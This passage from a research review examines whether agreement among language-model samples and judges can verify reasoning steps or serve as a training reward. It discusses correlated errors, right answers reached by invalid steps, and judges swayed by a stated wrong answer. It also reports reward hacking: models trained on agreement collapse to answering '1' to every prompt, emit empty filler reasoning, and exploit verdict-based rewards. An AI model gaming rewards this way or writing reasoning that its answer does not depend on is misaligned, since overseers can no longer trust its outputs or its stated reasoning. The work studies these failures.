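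| Models from different developers | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The 0.68 for a single model does not contradict the independence of its samples, because it is a correlation across problems. If p is a model's chance of solving a particular problem and a is its average over all problems, the correlation between two of its samples is

ρ = Var(p)/[a(1 − a)].

A high value means that the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. Two samples for the same problem then tend to succeed or fail together, even though neither affects the other.

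Using different models reduces the correlation, but much of it remains. The benefit of mixing developers is less clear than it appears from the averages. On three of the five sets, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than the mixed panel's, and without AIME 2024, both averages are 0.49.

Liu uses the correlation to predict how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. Liu assumes that p varies between problems following a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values from 0 to 1. If four voters were each wrong on 40% of problems and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 2.6% of problems. With a correlation of 0.47, this rises to about 18%, and with 0.68 to about 26%.

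They must also choose the same wrong answer. If each erring model picks the most attractive wrong answer with probability s, the predicted rate of unanimous errors is

s⁴ × chance that all four are wrong.

With s = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.47, this is about 1.1%. A refined version that allows for several attractive wrong answers predicted the rate on seven benchmarks with an average error of 0.9 percentage points. It matched GPQA almost exactly but predicted 2.2% for OlympiadBench, where the actual rate was 4.0%. The prediction requires a sample of problems with known answers, although the jury does not.

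Adding votes gives diminishing returns. A standard approximation is that n votes with correlation ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.47, four votes are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and nine are worth about 1.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about panels of judges.

### Shared blind spots in verdicts

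Models that judge claims can share errors, just as solvers do. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models from different developers whether short factual claims were true. The team had altered half the claims by changing a number or replacing a name. To exclude alterations that were too hard to detect, they counted unanimous errors only on claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected.

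The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names. If they had erred independently at the same individual rates, they would have unanimously accepted about 5% and 0.2%. The judges also had little relevant knowledge. On held-out claims in the number set, they accepted 43% of the altered claims and only 58% of the true ones by majority vote.

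Larger judges did not solve the problem. Of the 190 scientific claims that published evidence contradicted, the small panel unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

When the small judges received a trusted reference with each claim, unanimous acceptance fell to zero for altered numbers, altered names and the scientific claims. This is close to a best case, because the references directly contradicted many of the alterations. With sentences from a simple keyword search instead, the panel accepted by majority vote only about 2% of the false scientific claims, down from 21%, but also only about 30% of the true ones, down from 60% without references.

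The majority accepted about 14% of self-contradictory claims with a reference, compared with 1.3% without one. The judges may have checked the claim against the reference and paid less attention to the claim's internal logic. This matters for reasoning steps because an invalid inference often resembles an internal contradiction more than a wrong fact. A reference could confirm that 20% of 80 is 16 without exposing a mistaken inference drawn from it.

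### Recomputing agreed values

A checker can also test an agreed value against the data it came from. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply this check to long office tasks that end in a report, a spreadsheet or code. They first examined ten rollouts per task from Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks. When all ten rollouts agreed on a value, the benchmark's grader marked it wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one rollout had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

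VeriHarness uses the same model to check the rollouts, with access to the task's files but not to the correct answers. One process investigates disagreements. Another, the consensus challenger, looks for errors the rollouts share by recalculating values from the raw data, comparing labels with the source and searching for requirements that every rollout missed. In the paper's worked example, the rollouts disagree about a company's revenue but all give it in dollars, while the source file shows the currency is euros. The model then revises the most promising rollout using the evidence from both processes.

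With Claude Opus 4.8, a single rollout scored an average of 49.6 over five benchmarks. The average rose to 52.6 with the consensus challenger alone, 54.3 with the disagreement process alone and 56.1 with both. A simpler checker with the same file access and a chance to revise scored 53.1, so access to evidence explains only part of the gain. The full method also relied on human-written instructions on how such documents tend to go wrong.

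Choosing among existing rollouts did little to correct the errors they shared. On APEX-Agents, it raised scores over the average rollout by 6.1 points where the rollouts disagreed, but by only 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer.

The consensus challenger never rejected a claim that every rollout had right, but it missed shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. When the model wrote new checking instructions based on its failures, it included a warning against treating a recalculation that matches the rollouts as confirmation.

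Reasoning problems rarely come with source files to check a result against, but a checker can sometimes test the result against the problem itself. If a price is 80 after a 20% discount, the original price can't be 96, because 20% off 96 is 76.8. This rules out 96 even if all eight solutions agree on it. The test works without other samples, but it doesn't identify the step that introduced the error.

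## Right results from wrong steps, and right steps that few samples take

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right value, 1/4, but the rule is invalid because it would also turn 16/65 into 1/5. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction as an example of numerical coincidence. The example also contradicts the premise that an invalid step changes something that a method compares. If seven other solutions divide the top and bottom by 16, all eight reach 1/4 and can continue from it in the same way.

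Comparing intermediate values or final answers therefore can't expose the error. Comparing continuations can't either, even when the correct answer is known, because nothing after 1/4 depends on how the solution got there. A method that compares the stated rules could flag the solution that cancels digits because no other solution does, but it would equally flag a valid solution that was the only one to halve both numbers four times.

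A judge can identify the error in the step if it checks the rule the step applies. A judge that only recalculates 16/64 as 0.25 would mark the step correct.

### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check each step of Llama and Qwen solutions that reached the right answer. A solution counted as a false positive if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical, calculation or conceptual error. The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

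In one false positive, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a competition problem by describing a plan in seven steps with headings, did none of the calculations, and gave the right answer, 245. In another, a Qwen model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. Comparing intermediate values could catch the miscalculation, but the first solution has almost no values to compare.

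Accuracy generally rose with up to 256 solutions per problem and a reward model to help choose among them, but the gap between answer accuracy and human-checked accuracy remained. The gap was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right answer, even by luck. Wang and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning.

They also found more false positives on harder problems. A simple model by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps explain why. Suppose a share α of solutions have valid reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the rest reach it by luck with probability ε. The flawed share of right-answer solutions is then

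ε(1 − α)/[α + ε(1 − α)].

If a flawed solution has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer (ε = 10%), flawed solutions produce about 2% of correct answers when the model reasons validly 80% of the time, and 29% when it does so 20% of the time. The share is higher on harder problems because more solutions are flawed and fewer are valid, even though each flawed solution is no more likely to reach the right answer.

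Mang and colleagues had annotators check 859 solutions in which two versions of Qwen3-4B reached the right answer. The annotators found flaws in 304 of them (35%), with a rate of 14% on MATH-500 problems and 53% on OlympiadBench problems. Ye and colleagues, using Claude as the judge, report flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with right answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Six kinds of flaw, including Miracle Steps

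Mang and colleagues identified six types of flaws in a Qwen3-4B model trained with rewards for correct answers. In one type, called a Miracle Step, a solution that has been going wrong suddenly produces a correct result without deriving it. The last column of the table applies the premise to each of the paper's examples.

| Type | Count | Example | Is an intermediate value wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
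| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0, but x is 2 | No |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | No |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts a true rule for every n | No |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | Yes |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which is true | No |
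| Irrelevant to the outcome | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | Yes |

Of the 131 flaws, 95 belong to types whose example leaves every value correct. This count is only a rough guide, because flaws of the same type can differ. In another numerical coincidence from the paper, a solution gives a probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way. Comparing intermediate values could expose the wrong fraction. Even so, many invalid steps probably produce no wrong value that such a comparison could detect.

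Answers reached through Miracle Steps may also agree for the wrong reason. When the model was made to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized some answers from its training data, though they describe the evidence as correlational. A memorized answer could recur in many samples regardless of the reasoning before it, so agreement on it would be weak evidence that the steps are correct.

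Their remedy is a reward model that scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for the problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, and the team dropped problems where Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer, so the method is not label-free. Training with this reward reduced Miracle Steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. However, that count leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, and this reward can't discourage those flaws. In the human-checked sample, 38% of right-answer solutions were flawed after training on answers and 33% after training on rubrics, a much smaller difference.

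The paper's most striking result is that the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one verified solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini verified the solutions, and in the comparison with human annotators it accepted 9 of the 304 flawed ones, or about 3%. The chance of accepting a flawed solution grows with the number of samples. If a model wrote 100 flawed solutions with the right answer to a problem and Gemini judged each independently, it would accept at least one about 95% of the time.

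### When a harmless error should count

The best evidence for newer models comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of these contained a false claim. Eight of the errors were in exploratory passages or were corrected later, seven were in side remarks, seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the conclusion, and two invalidated the argument for the answer.

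The flawed share of right-answer solutions therefore depends heavily on which errors count:

| Errors that count | Solutions | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 24 | 15.6% |
| Except exploratory or repaired errors | 16 | 10.4% |
| Except side remarks as well | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only errors that break the argument | 2 | 1.3% |

One of the two broken arguments, like the cancelled sixes, reaches the right answer by a wrong step. The model was asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is attached to the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about frequency. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

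The rate also depends on whether omissions count as errors. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing proof as an error if the claim was plausible and not false, while Wang and colleagues counted skipped steps and Mang and colleagues counted unchecked conditions. Mang and colleagues told the Gemini judge to excuse errors that a solution corrects itself, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats every prefix after an error as erroneous, even if the solution later corrects the error. The rates of 35%, 26% and 16% come from different definitions, models and problems, so they don't show that reasoning has improved.

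Strictly, all 24 solutions contain an invalid step, because a false claim doesn't follow from the problem. Whether to penalise it depends on what the label is for. In training, a reward should discourage reasoning that would fail on another problem, such as cancelling digits, even though it gives the right answer for 16/64. But penalising the whole passage containing a repaired error could also discourage the model from checking its work. A false side remark may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but it does matter to a reader who wants to learn from the explanation.

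Agreement signals also can't distinguish a true side remark from a false one if no other solution mentions the subject, because both get the same support.

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight models could detect the errors by reading the solutions. Without the reference answer, the models flagged an average of 45% to 57% of the solutions in each of the three harmless groups. They flagged the broken arguments 88% of the time, which is encouraging, but there were only two of them. Giving the models the right answer raised detection by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions with right answers, detection changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so knowing the answer did not clearly help the models detect the errors that comparing answers also misses.

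### A rare lemma under three signals

The opposite mistake is to reject a valid step because few samples contain it. Suppose eight solutions add the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Six pair them as 1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on, and get 25 × 100 = 2,500. One counts only 24 pairs and gets 2,400. The last solution has three steps:

1. There are 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99.
2. The first n odd numbers add up to n².
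3. The sum is therefore 50² = 2,500.

The second step is a correct lemma, or supporting result, that no other sample uses. In a simple vote over statements, it has 1/8 support, the same as the mistaken count of 24 pairs, so a rule that rejects steps with low support would reject both.

The verdicts in Hu and colleagues' SSC-GRPO better distinguish the wrong count from the lemma, because other solutions contradict the count but don't mention the lemma. But if the six pairing solutions support steps 1 and 3 and the miscounted one contradicts them, each of these steps scores 6 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 4.6, while the lemma scores 0. The lemma's score is then 1.41 standard deviations below its solution's mean, so its weight falls to 0.93 and the other two weights rise to about 1.04. The method still reinforces the lemma because the answer is right, but less than the routine steps around it.

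A continuation test scores the lemma by how often the model reaches the known answer from it, regardless of how rarely the model samples the lemma. If all eight continuations correctly use n = 50, the lemma gets a perfect score. If five of them mistakenly use n = 99 and end with 9,801, it scores only 3/8. A label-free test that treats the most common answer as correct would choose 9,801. The lemma is equally valid in both cases, so a low score may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with it.

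A self-verdict depends on whether the model recognises the lemma or can check it. Suppose a judge gives steps 1 and 3 a 0.95 probability of being correct and gives the lemma a probability p. Under the scoring rule that Gadetsky and colleagues use, "no error" scores higher than "error at step 2" if 0.95p > 1 − p, or p > 0.51. A judge that recognises the lemma would easily exceed this threshold. One that requires a proof might not, and its verdict could be correct, because ProcessBench's definition of an error can include a missing justification. The number of samples that contain the lemma does not directly affect the verdict, although a model may also give a lower probability to results that it rarely uses.

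### Missing cases and corrections

Sometimes the rare step is what makes a solution complete. One question that Mang and colleagues gave to GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4-Sonnet and o4-mini involves two rectangles, with the points D, E, C and F on one line. The question doesn't give the points' order, and all four models overlooked the other possible arrangements. A solution that ruled those out would contain a step the others lacked. If its final answer was the same length the others found, neither a statement vote nor a continuation test would give it any credit for that step.

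A judge could also miss the omission. Every step the four models wrote might look sound on its own, so the judge would have to check for missing cases. Judging steps one at a time is poorly suited to this, because no step is wrong until one states that all cases are covered.

A step that corrects a common error scores worse in a statement vote, because most other solutions contradict it rather than ignore it. In the discount example, the valid equation 0.8p = 80 conflicts with the five solutions that give 96. A continuation test should score this correction higher, because most continuations from it would probably reach 100. But if the model returns to its usual method after the correction, the continuations will again tend to repeat the common error.

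### Measurements of wrongly rejected valid work

Several studies report how often a checker rejects sound solutions, but not how often a rare step is the reason. Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected 93 (17%) of the 555 right-answer solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators considered sound. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations", but these 93 were 24% of all the solutions it flagged. It rejected 18% of the sound solutions to MATH-500 problems and 16% of those to OlympiadBench problems, so the false alarms were not confined to hard mathematics.

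Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses a supervised PRM to rank solutions with correct answers so that training can leave out those with weak process scores. Removing the lower half eliminated 66% of the flawed solutions. Since 26% of the solutions were flawed, it must also have eliminated about 44% of the sound ones. Random removal would have eliminated 50% of each. The filter reduced the flawed share from 26% to 18%, which may be worthwhile when samples are easy to generate, but a low rank was weak evidence that any particular solution was flawed.

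The models that checked physics solutions varied far more. Without the reference answer, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrongly flagged 4% of the 130 error-free solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 18%, and Llama-3.3-70B flagged 46%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 92%, so its 97% detection rate on flawed solutions is almost no evidence that it can tell them from error-free ones.

None of these figures separates common methods from rare ones. To do that, researchers would need to label valid steps by hand, count how many other samples contain each one, and compare rejection rates for common and rare steps of similar difficulty.

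Yeadon and colleagues isolated another cause of wrongful rejection. They took 50 error-free solutions and told seven of the models that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model flagged an intermediate step instead of the conclusion, although the reasoning had not changed.

The reverse change made models miss real errors. The team gave the models flawed solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact location of the first error when it had no reference answer. When told the wrong answer was correct, the model accepted the solution in 55% of these cases, compared with 1% when it received the true answer.

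These results suggest that giving a judge the majority answer as a reference is risky. If most samples share a wrong answer, the judge may find imaginary errors in the few sound solutions and overlook real ones in the rest. The models in this experiment were told that the answer was certain, so the effect would probably be smaller if the prompt described it as a guess.

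## What training on agreement does to the signal

Treating agreement as evidence of validity also requires that the two remain linked after training. But a simple calculation shows how training can increase a step's support without any new evidence that the step is valid.

### Three rounds on a 5:3 split

In the discount problem, five of eight samples contain the invalid step that leads to 96, and three contain the valid equation 0.8p = 80. The odds in favour of the majority step are therefore 5/3. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each round of training multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.72. A model exponentiates its internal scores to get probabilities, so this happens if each round widens the gap between the two steps' scores by 1. After t rounds, the majority step's share is

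share = (5/3)eᵗ / [1 + (5/3)eᵗ].

| Round | Majority step | Other step | Entropy, bits | Chance that eight samples all contain the majority step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.95 | 2% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.68 | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.38 | 54% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.19 | 79% |

Agreement rises and entropy falls in every round, even though the update doesn't depend on whether either step is valid. The damage is also hard to repair later. A perfect checker given eight samples would almost always find the valid equation before training, but only about 21% of the time after three rounds.

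If five samples had contained the valid step and three the invalid one, every number in the table would be the same, but training would have raised the valid step's share from 62.5% to 97%. In this favourable case, training on agreement would make a single sample nearly as reliable as a vote, without using any labels.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves a more general result for the answers to a single problem. The training objective combines a reward for agreement with a term of strength c that pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equal probability. If c is below 1/n, training almost always ends with the initially most common answer still the most common. A stronger pull can keep other answers among the samples, but it doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

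The pull needed to stop one answer from taking over also grows as that answer becomes more likely. If the other answers are equally likely, the required pull rises from 1/n at the start, where n is the number of answers, to n/[4(n − 1)] when the leading answer has half the probability. For ten answers, it rises from 0.10 to 0.28, so it is easier to intervene early.

### TTRL and the majority answer

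*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies this idea to final answers. It samples 64 solutions to each question and takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label. It then trains on 32 of the solutions with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if a solution's answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The questions come from the test benchmark, but training does not use the known answers.

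*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) later ran TTRL as a baseline for its method. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Reported by | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Zuo and colleagues | 23.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zuo and colleagues | 31.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zuo and colleagues | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Bai and colleagues | 31.7 | 54.0 |
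| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Bai and colleagues | 39.5 | 46.0 |

Two teams found these large gains with different models. TTRL also did better than the odds calculation would suggest. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, single-sample accuracy could rise only to about the accuracy of the initial vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B exceeded that level by more than 20 points, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

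Some of this shared improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL on those problems, it scored 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish or to state its answer clearly. A majority-vote reward can fix this because only a readable answer can match the majority, but the higher score doesn't show that the steps became more valid.

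TTRL can also help when most pseudo-labels are wrong. When training on AIME 2024 began, only 37% of the majority answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B used as pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common because the base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

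However, training on a given problem can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose 64 answers include ten copies of one wrong answer, three right answers and 51 other wrong ones. The 51 get the correct reward, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But if GRPO uses all 64 answers, it encourages only the most common wrong answer, giving each copy an advantage of about +2.32 and every other answer, including the three right ones, −0.43.

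### How long the gains last

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models with majority-vote rewards on larger datasets, separate from the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets peaked at about double its initial level. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak from training on known answers.

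The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. When the model trained on agreement with this set, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on known answers kept improving it. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began before the model had seen the whole dataset once. Training on the easier MATH set also led to a collapse in accuracy, but only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when trained on DAPO.

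After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered every prompt with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. The agreement reward had jumped as accuracy fell, because giving the same answer every time produces perfect agreement.

The odds calculation does not predict this failure. In that calculation, training strengthens the leading answer to each problem, and 1 was probably not the leading answer to most of them. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can learn one response that earns the full reward everywhere. Training on agreement can therefore reinforce a mistake the model already tends to make, or teach the model to give an answer that does not depend on the question.

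Accuracy did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer in every sample for such a small set, so all the rewards for a problem are equal and training has nothing more to reinforce. With a large dataset, the model keeps encountering problems on which its samples disagree.

Later work suggests that the decline is general. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with TTRL, compared rewards based on a model's own agreement or certainty. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended more on the initial model, especially on how well its confidence matched correctness, than on engineering choices. The paper proposes using the number of training steps before collapse as a quick indicator of how much a model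 can gain from reinforcement learning.

He et al. also report preliminary evidence that rewards from self-verification can sustain improvement without this collapse. The earlier uPRM and SPARK experiments give reason for caution, because models there also learned to exploit rewards based on verdicts.

### Answer-level and step-level evidence

These results mostly concern answers rather than steps. TTRL and the method that Shafayat and colleagues tested reward only the final answer, and Hwang and Hwang also study competing answers. CoVo and token-entropy rewards, which He and colleagues include in their taxonomy, use the intermediate text, but each gives one reward to the whole solution.

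None of the training runs described earlier rewards agreement on individual steps without also using known answers, so applying the collapse results to a reward for step-level agreement is an extrapolation.

This is plausible because a model can reach agreement even more easily through steps. It could begin every solution to the discount problem with "the item costs 80 after a 20% discount", which is valid and would have full support but only repeats the question. If the reward were the average agreement of a solution's steps, adding more such lines would raise it without bringing the model closer to the answer.

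### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse on DAPO, one of them in two versions.

| Remedy | Labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy peaks on a validation set | Known answers to 1% of DAPO | Accuracy near its peak on the other test sets |
| Take all pseudo-labels from the base model | None | Stable training, with accuracy comparable to the original method |
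| Train on the third of problems that the base model solves most often | Known answers | No collapse in three passes |
| Train on the third of problems with the most agreement | None | No collapse in three passes |

Fixed pseudo-labels remove the incentive to answer 1 to everything, because the model's later answers can't change the label. They also cast doubt on how much TTRL gains from updating its labels as the model improves, which Zuo and colleagues consider one of its strengths. But if the base model's majority answer is wrong, say 96, every later update still rewards 96.

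Training on problems with high agreement has a similar weakness, because it keeps any problem on which nearly all samples make the same mistake. The reward also quickly reached about 90% of its maximum on the easy problems, which left the model little to learn. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still collapse with longer training.

Another option is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate that this bonus needs a coefficient above 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples if GRPO adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation, or two to three times as much if GRPO adds it afterwards. With 16 samples, the first threshold is about 0.37. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse. More problems had at least one right answer among 32 samples, but single-sample accuracy was lower than with ordinary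 TTRL. The bonus keeps rare answers available for a later checker, but it rewards them whether or not they are correct.

Rewording the question is a more promising way to expose shared errors. Bai and colleagues have the model rewrite each question, then take votes both within and across versions. This improved average accuracy over TTRL by about 2 to 8 points for the six Qwen models they tested. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses different views of the data, and a reward that does not depend directly on the current model.

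However, the rewriting prompt in TTVS includes the model's own majority answer and instructs the model to write versions of the question with that answer. If the majority answer to the discount problem is 96, which is wrong, the new version might be to find the price after a 20% increase from 80. The correct answer to that question is 96, so agreement across the two versions would reinforce the original mistake.

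Other methods are more selective about which majority answers they accept. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reserves positive labels for answers that meet strict consensus criteria. This should help when the samples are divided, but not when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer (the population bias that Wang and colleagues describe). *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check popular answers. This can reject a wrong answer however large its majority, provided the tool tests the right thing.

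### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Even rewards based on known answers do not ensure that the written reasoning affects the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the text before it. The method cuts the reasoning after each token k, makes the model answer immediately, and finds the probability pₖ of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. If the full reasoning has T tokens and gives that answer a probability of p_T, then

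CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as a yes-or-no distribution. It is zero when they are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. CIR is zero if the probability the model assigns to its answer stays the same from before it starts reasoning until the end.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can follow the reasoning without the question. The method removes the final answer from the reasoning, then has GPT-4o-mini derive an answer from the rest, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

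The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 separate tasks, including puzzles, matrix operations and geometry, and rewarded correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve even as the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average than models trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, models trained with reasoning did 18 points better.

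An extreme case came from Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt. If every sample contained that text, step-level agreement would be perfect.

On hard mathematics problems (Level 5 of MATH), CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. These gains are good evidence that outcome rewards can make reasoning more useful to the model and easier to follow. Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning improves when a task is hard to learn without it.

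A model trained on agreement can still reach a correct answer through invalid steps, as the paper's own example of improved reasoning shows. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The triangle's area is also 4.5, so the answer is right, but two of its three corners lie outside the region.

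Rewarding the measures directly has the same limitation, because an answer can depend heavily on nonsensical reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that adding either measure to the reward raised both and kept accuracy similar. But one model trained with the CIR reward was asked for the fewest swaps that would make a binary string alternate. It filled two lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, without deriving them, and answered 557.

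These experiments did not use agreement as a reward. But a majority-vote reward is the same kind of signal as a reward based on known answers, except that some of its labels are wrong, so there is little reason to expect it to protect the reasoning better.

### A held-out check on the steps

In the 5:3 example, agreement follows the same curve whichever step is valid, so it cannot show whether training has reduced the number of invalid steps. Accuracy on held-out problems is more informative and would quickly reveal a model that always answers 1, but the solution with the wrong triangle would still count as a success.

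A direct check would use problems held out of training. Researchers would save the model at several points during training, sample new solutions from each version, and have people mark the invalid steps without knowing which version wrote them. They would mainly compare the share of solutions with at least one invalid step. The share of steps that are invalid is less reliable because a model can lower it by splitting steps, as happened with SPARK.

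Researchers could use the same labels to check whether the signal still works by calculating, for each version of the model, how often a valid step has more support than an invalid step from the same problem. This figure could fall even as the model improves, if most samples share the remaining mistakes. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability. A comparison run trained with known answers for the same number of training steps would help show which changes come from rewarding agreement.

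The check would require people to label about 1,100 independent solutions from each version to detect a fall in flawed solutions from 25% to 20% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. ProcessBench can't replace these labels, because its solutions are a fixed set from other models. An automatic judge could label most of the new solutions, but people would need to recheck its error rate for each version, since training may shift the model towards mistakes that the judge misses.
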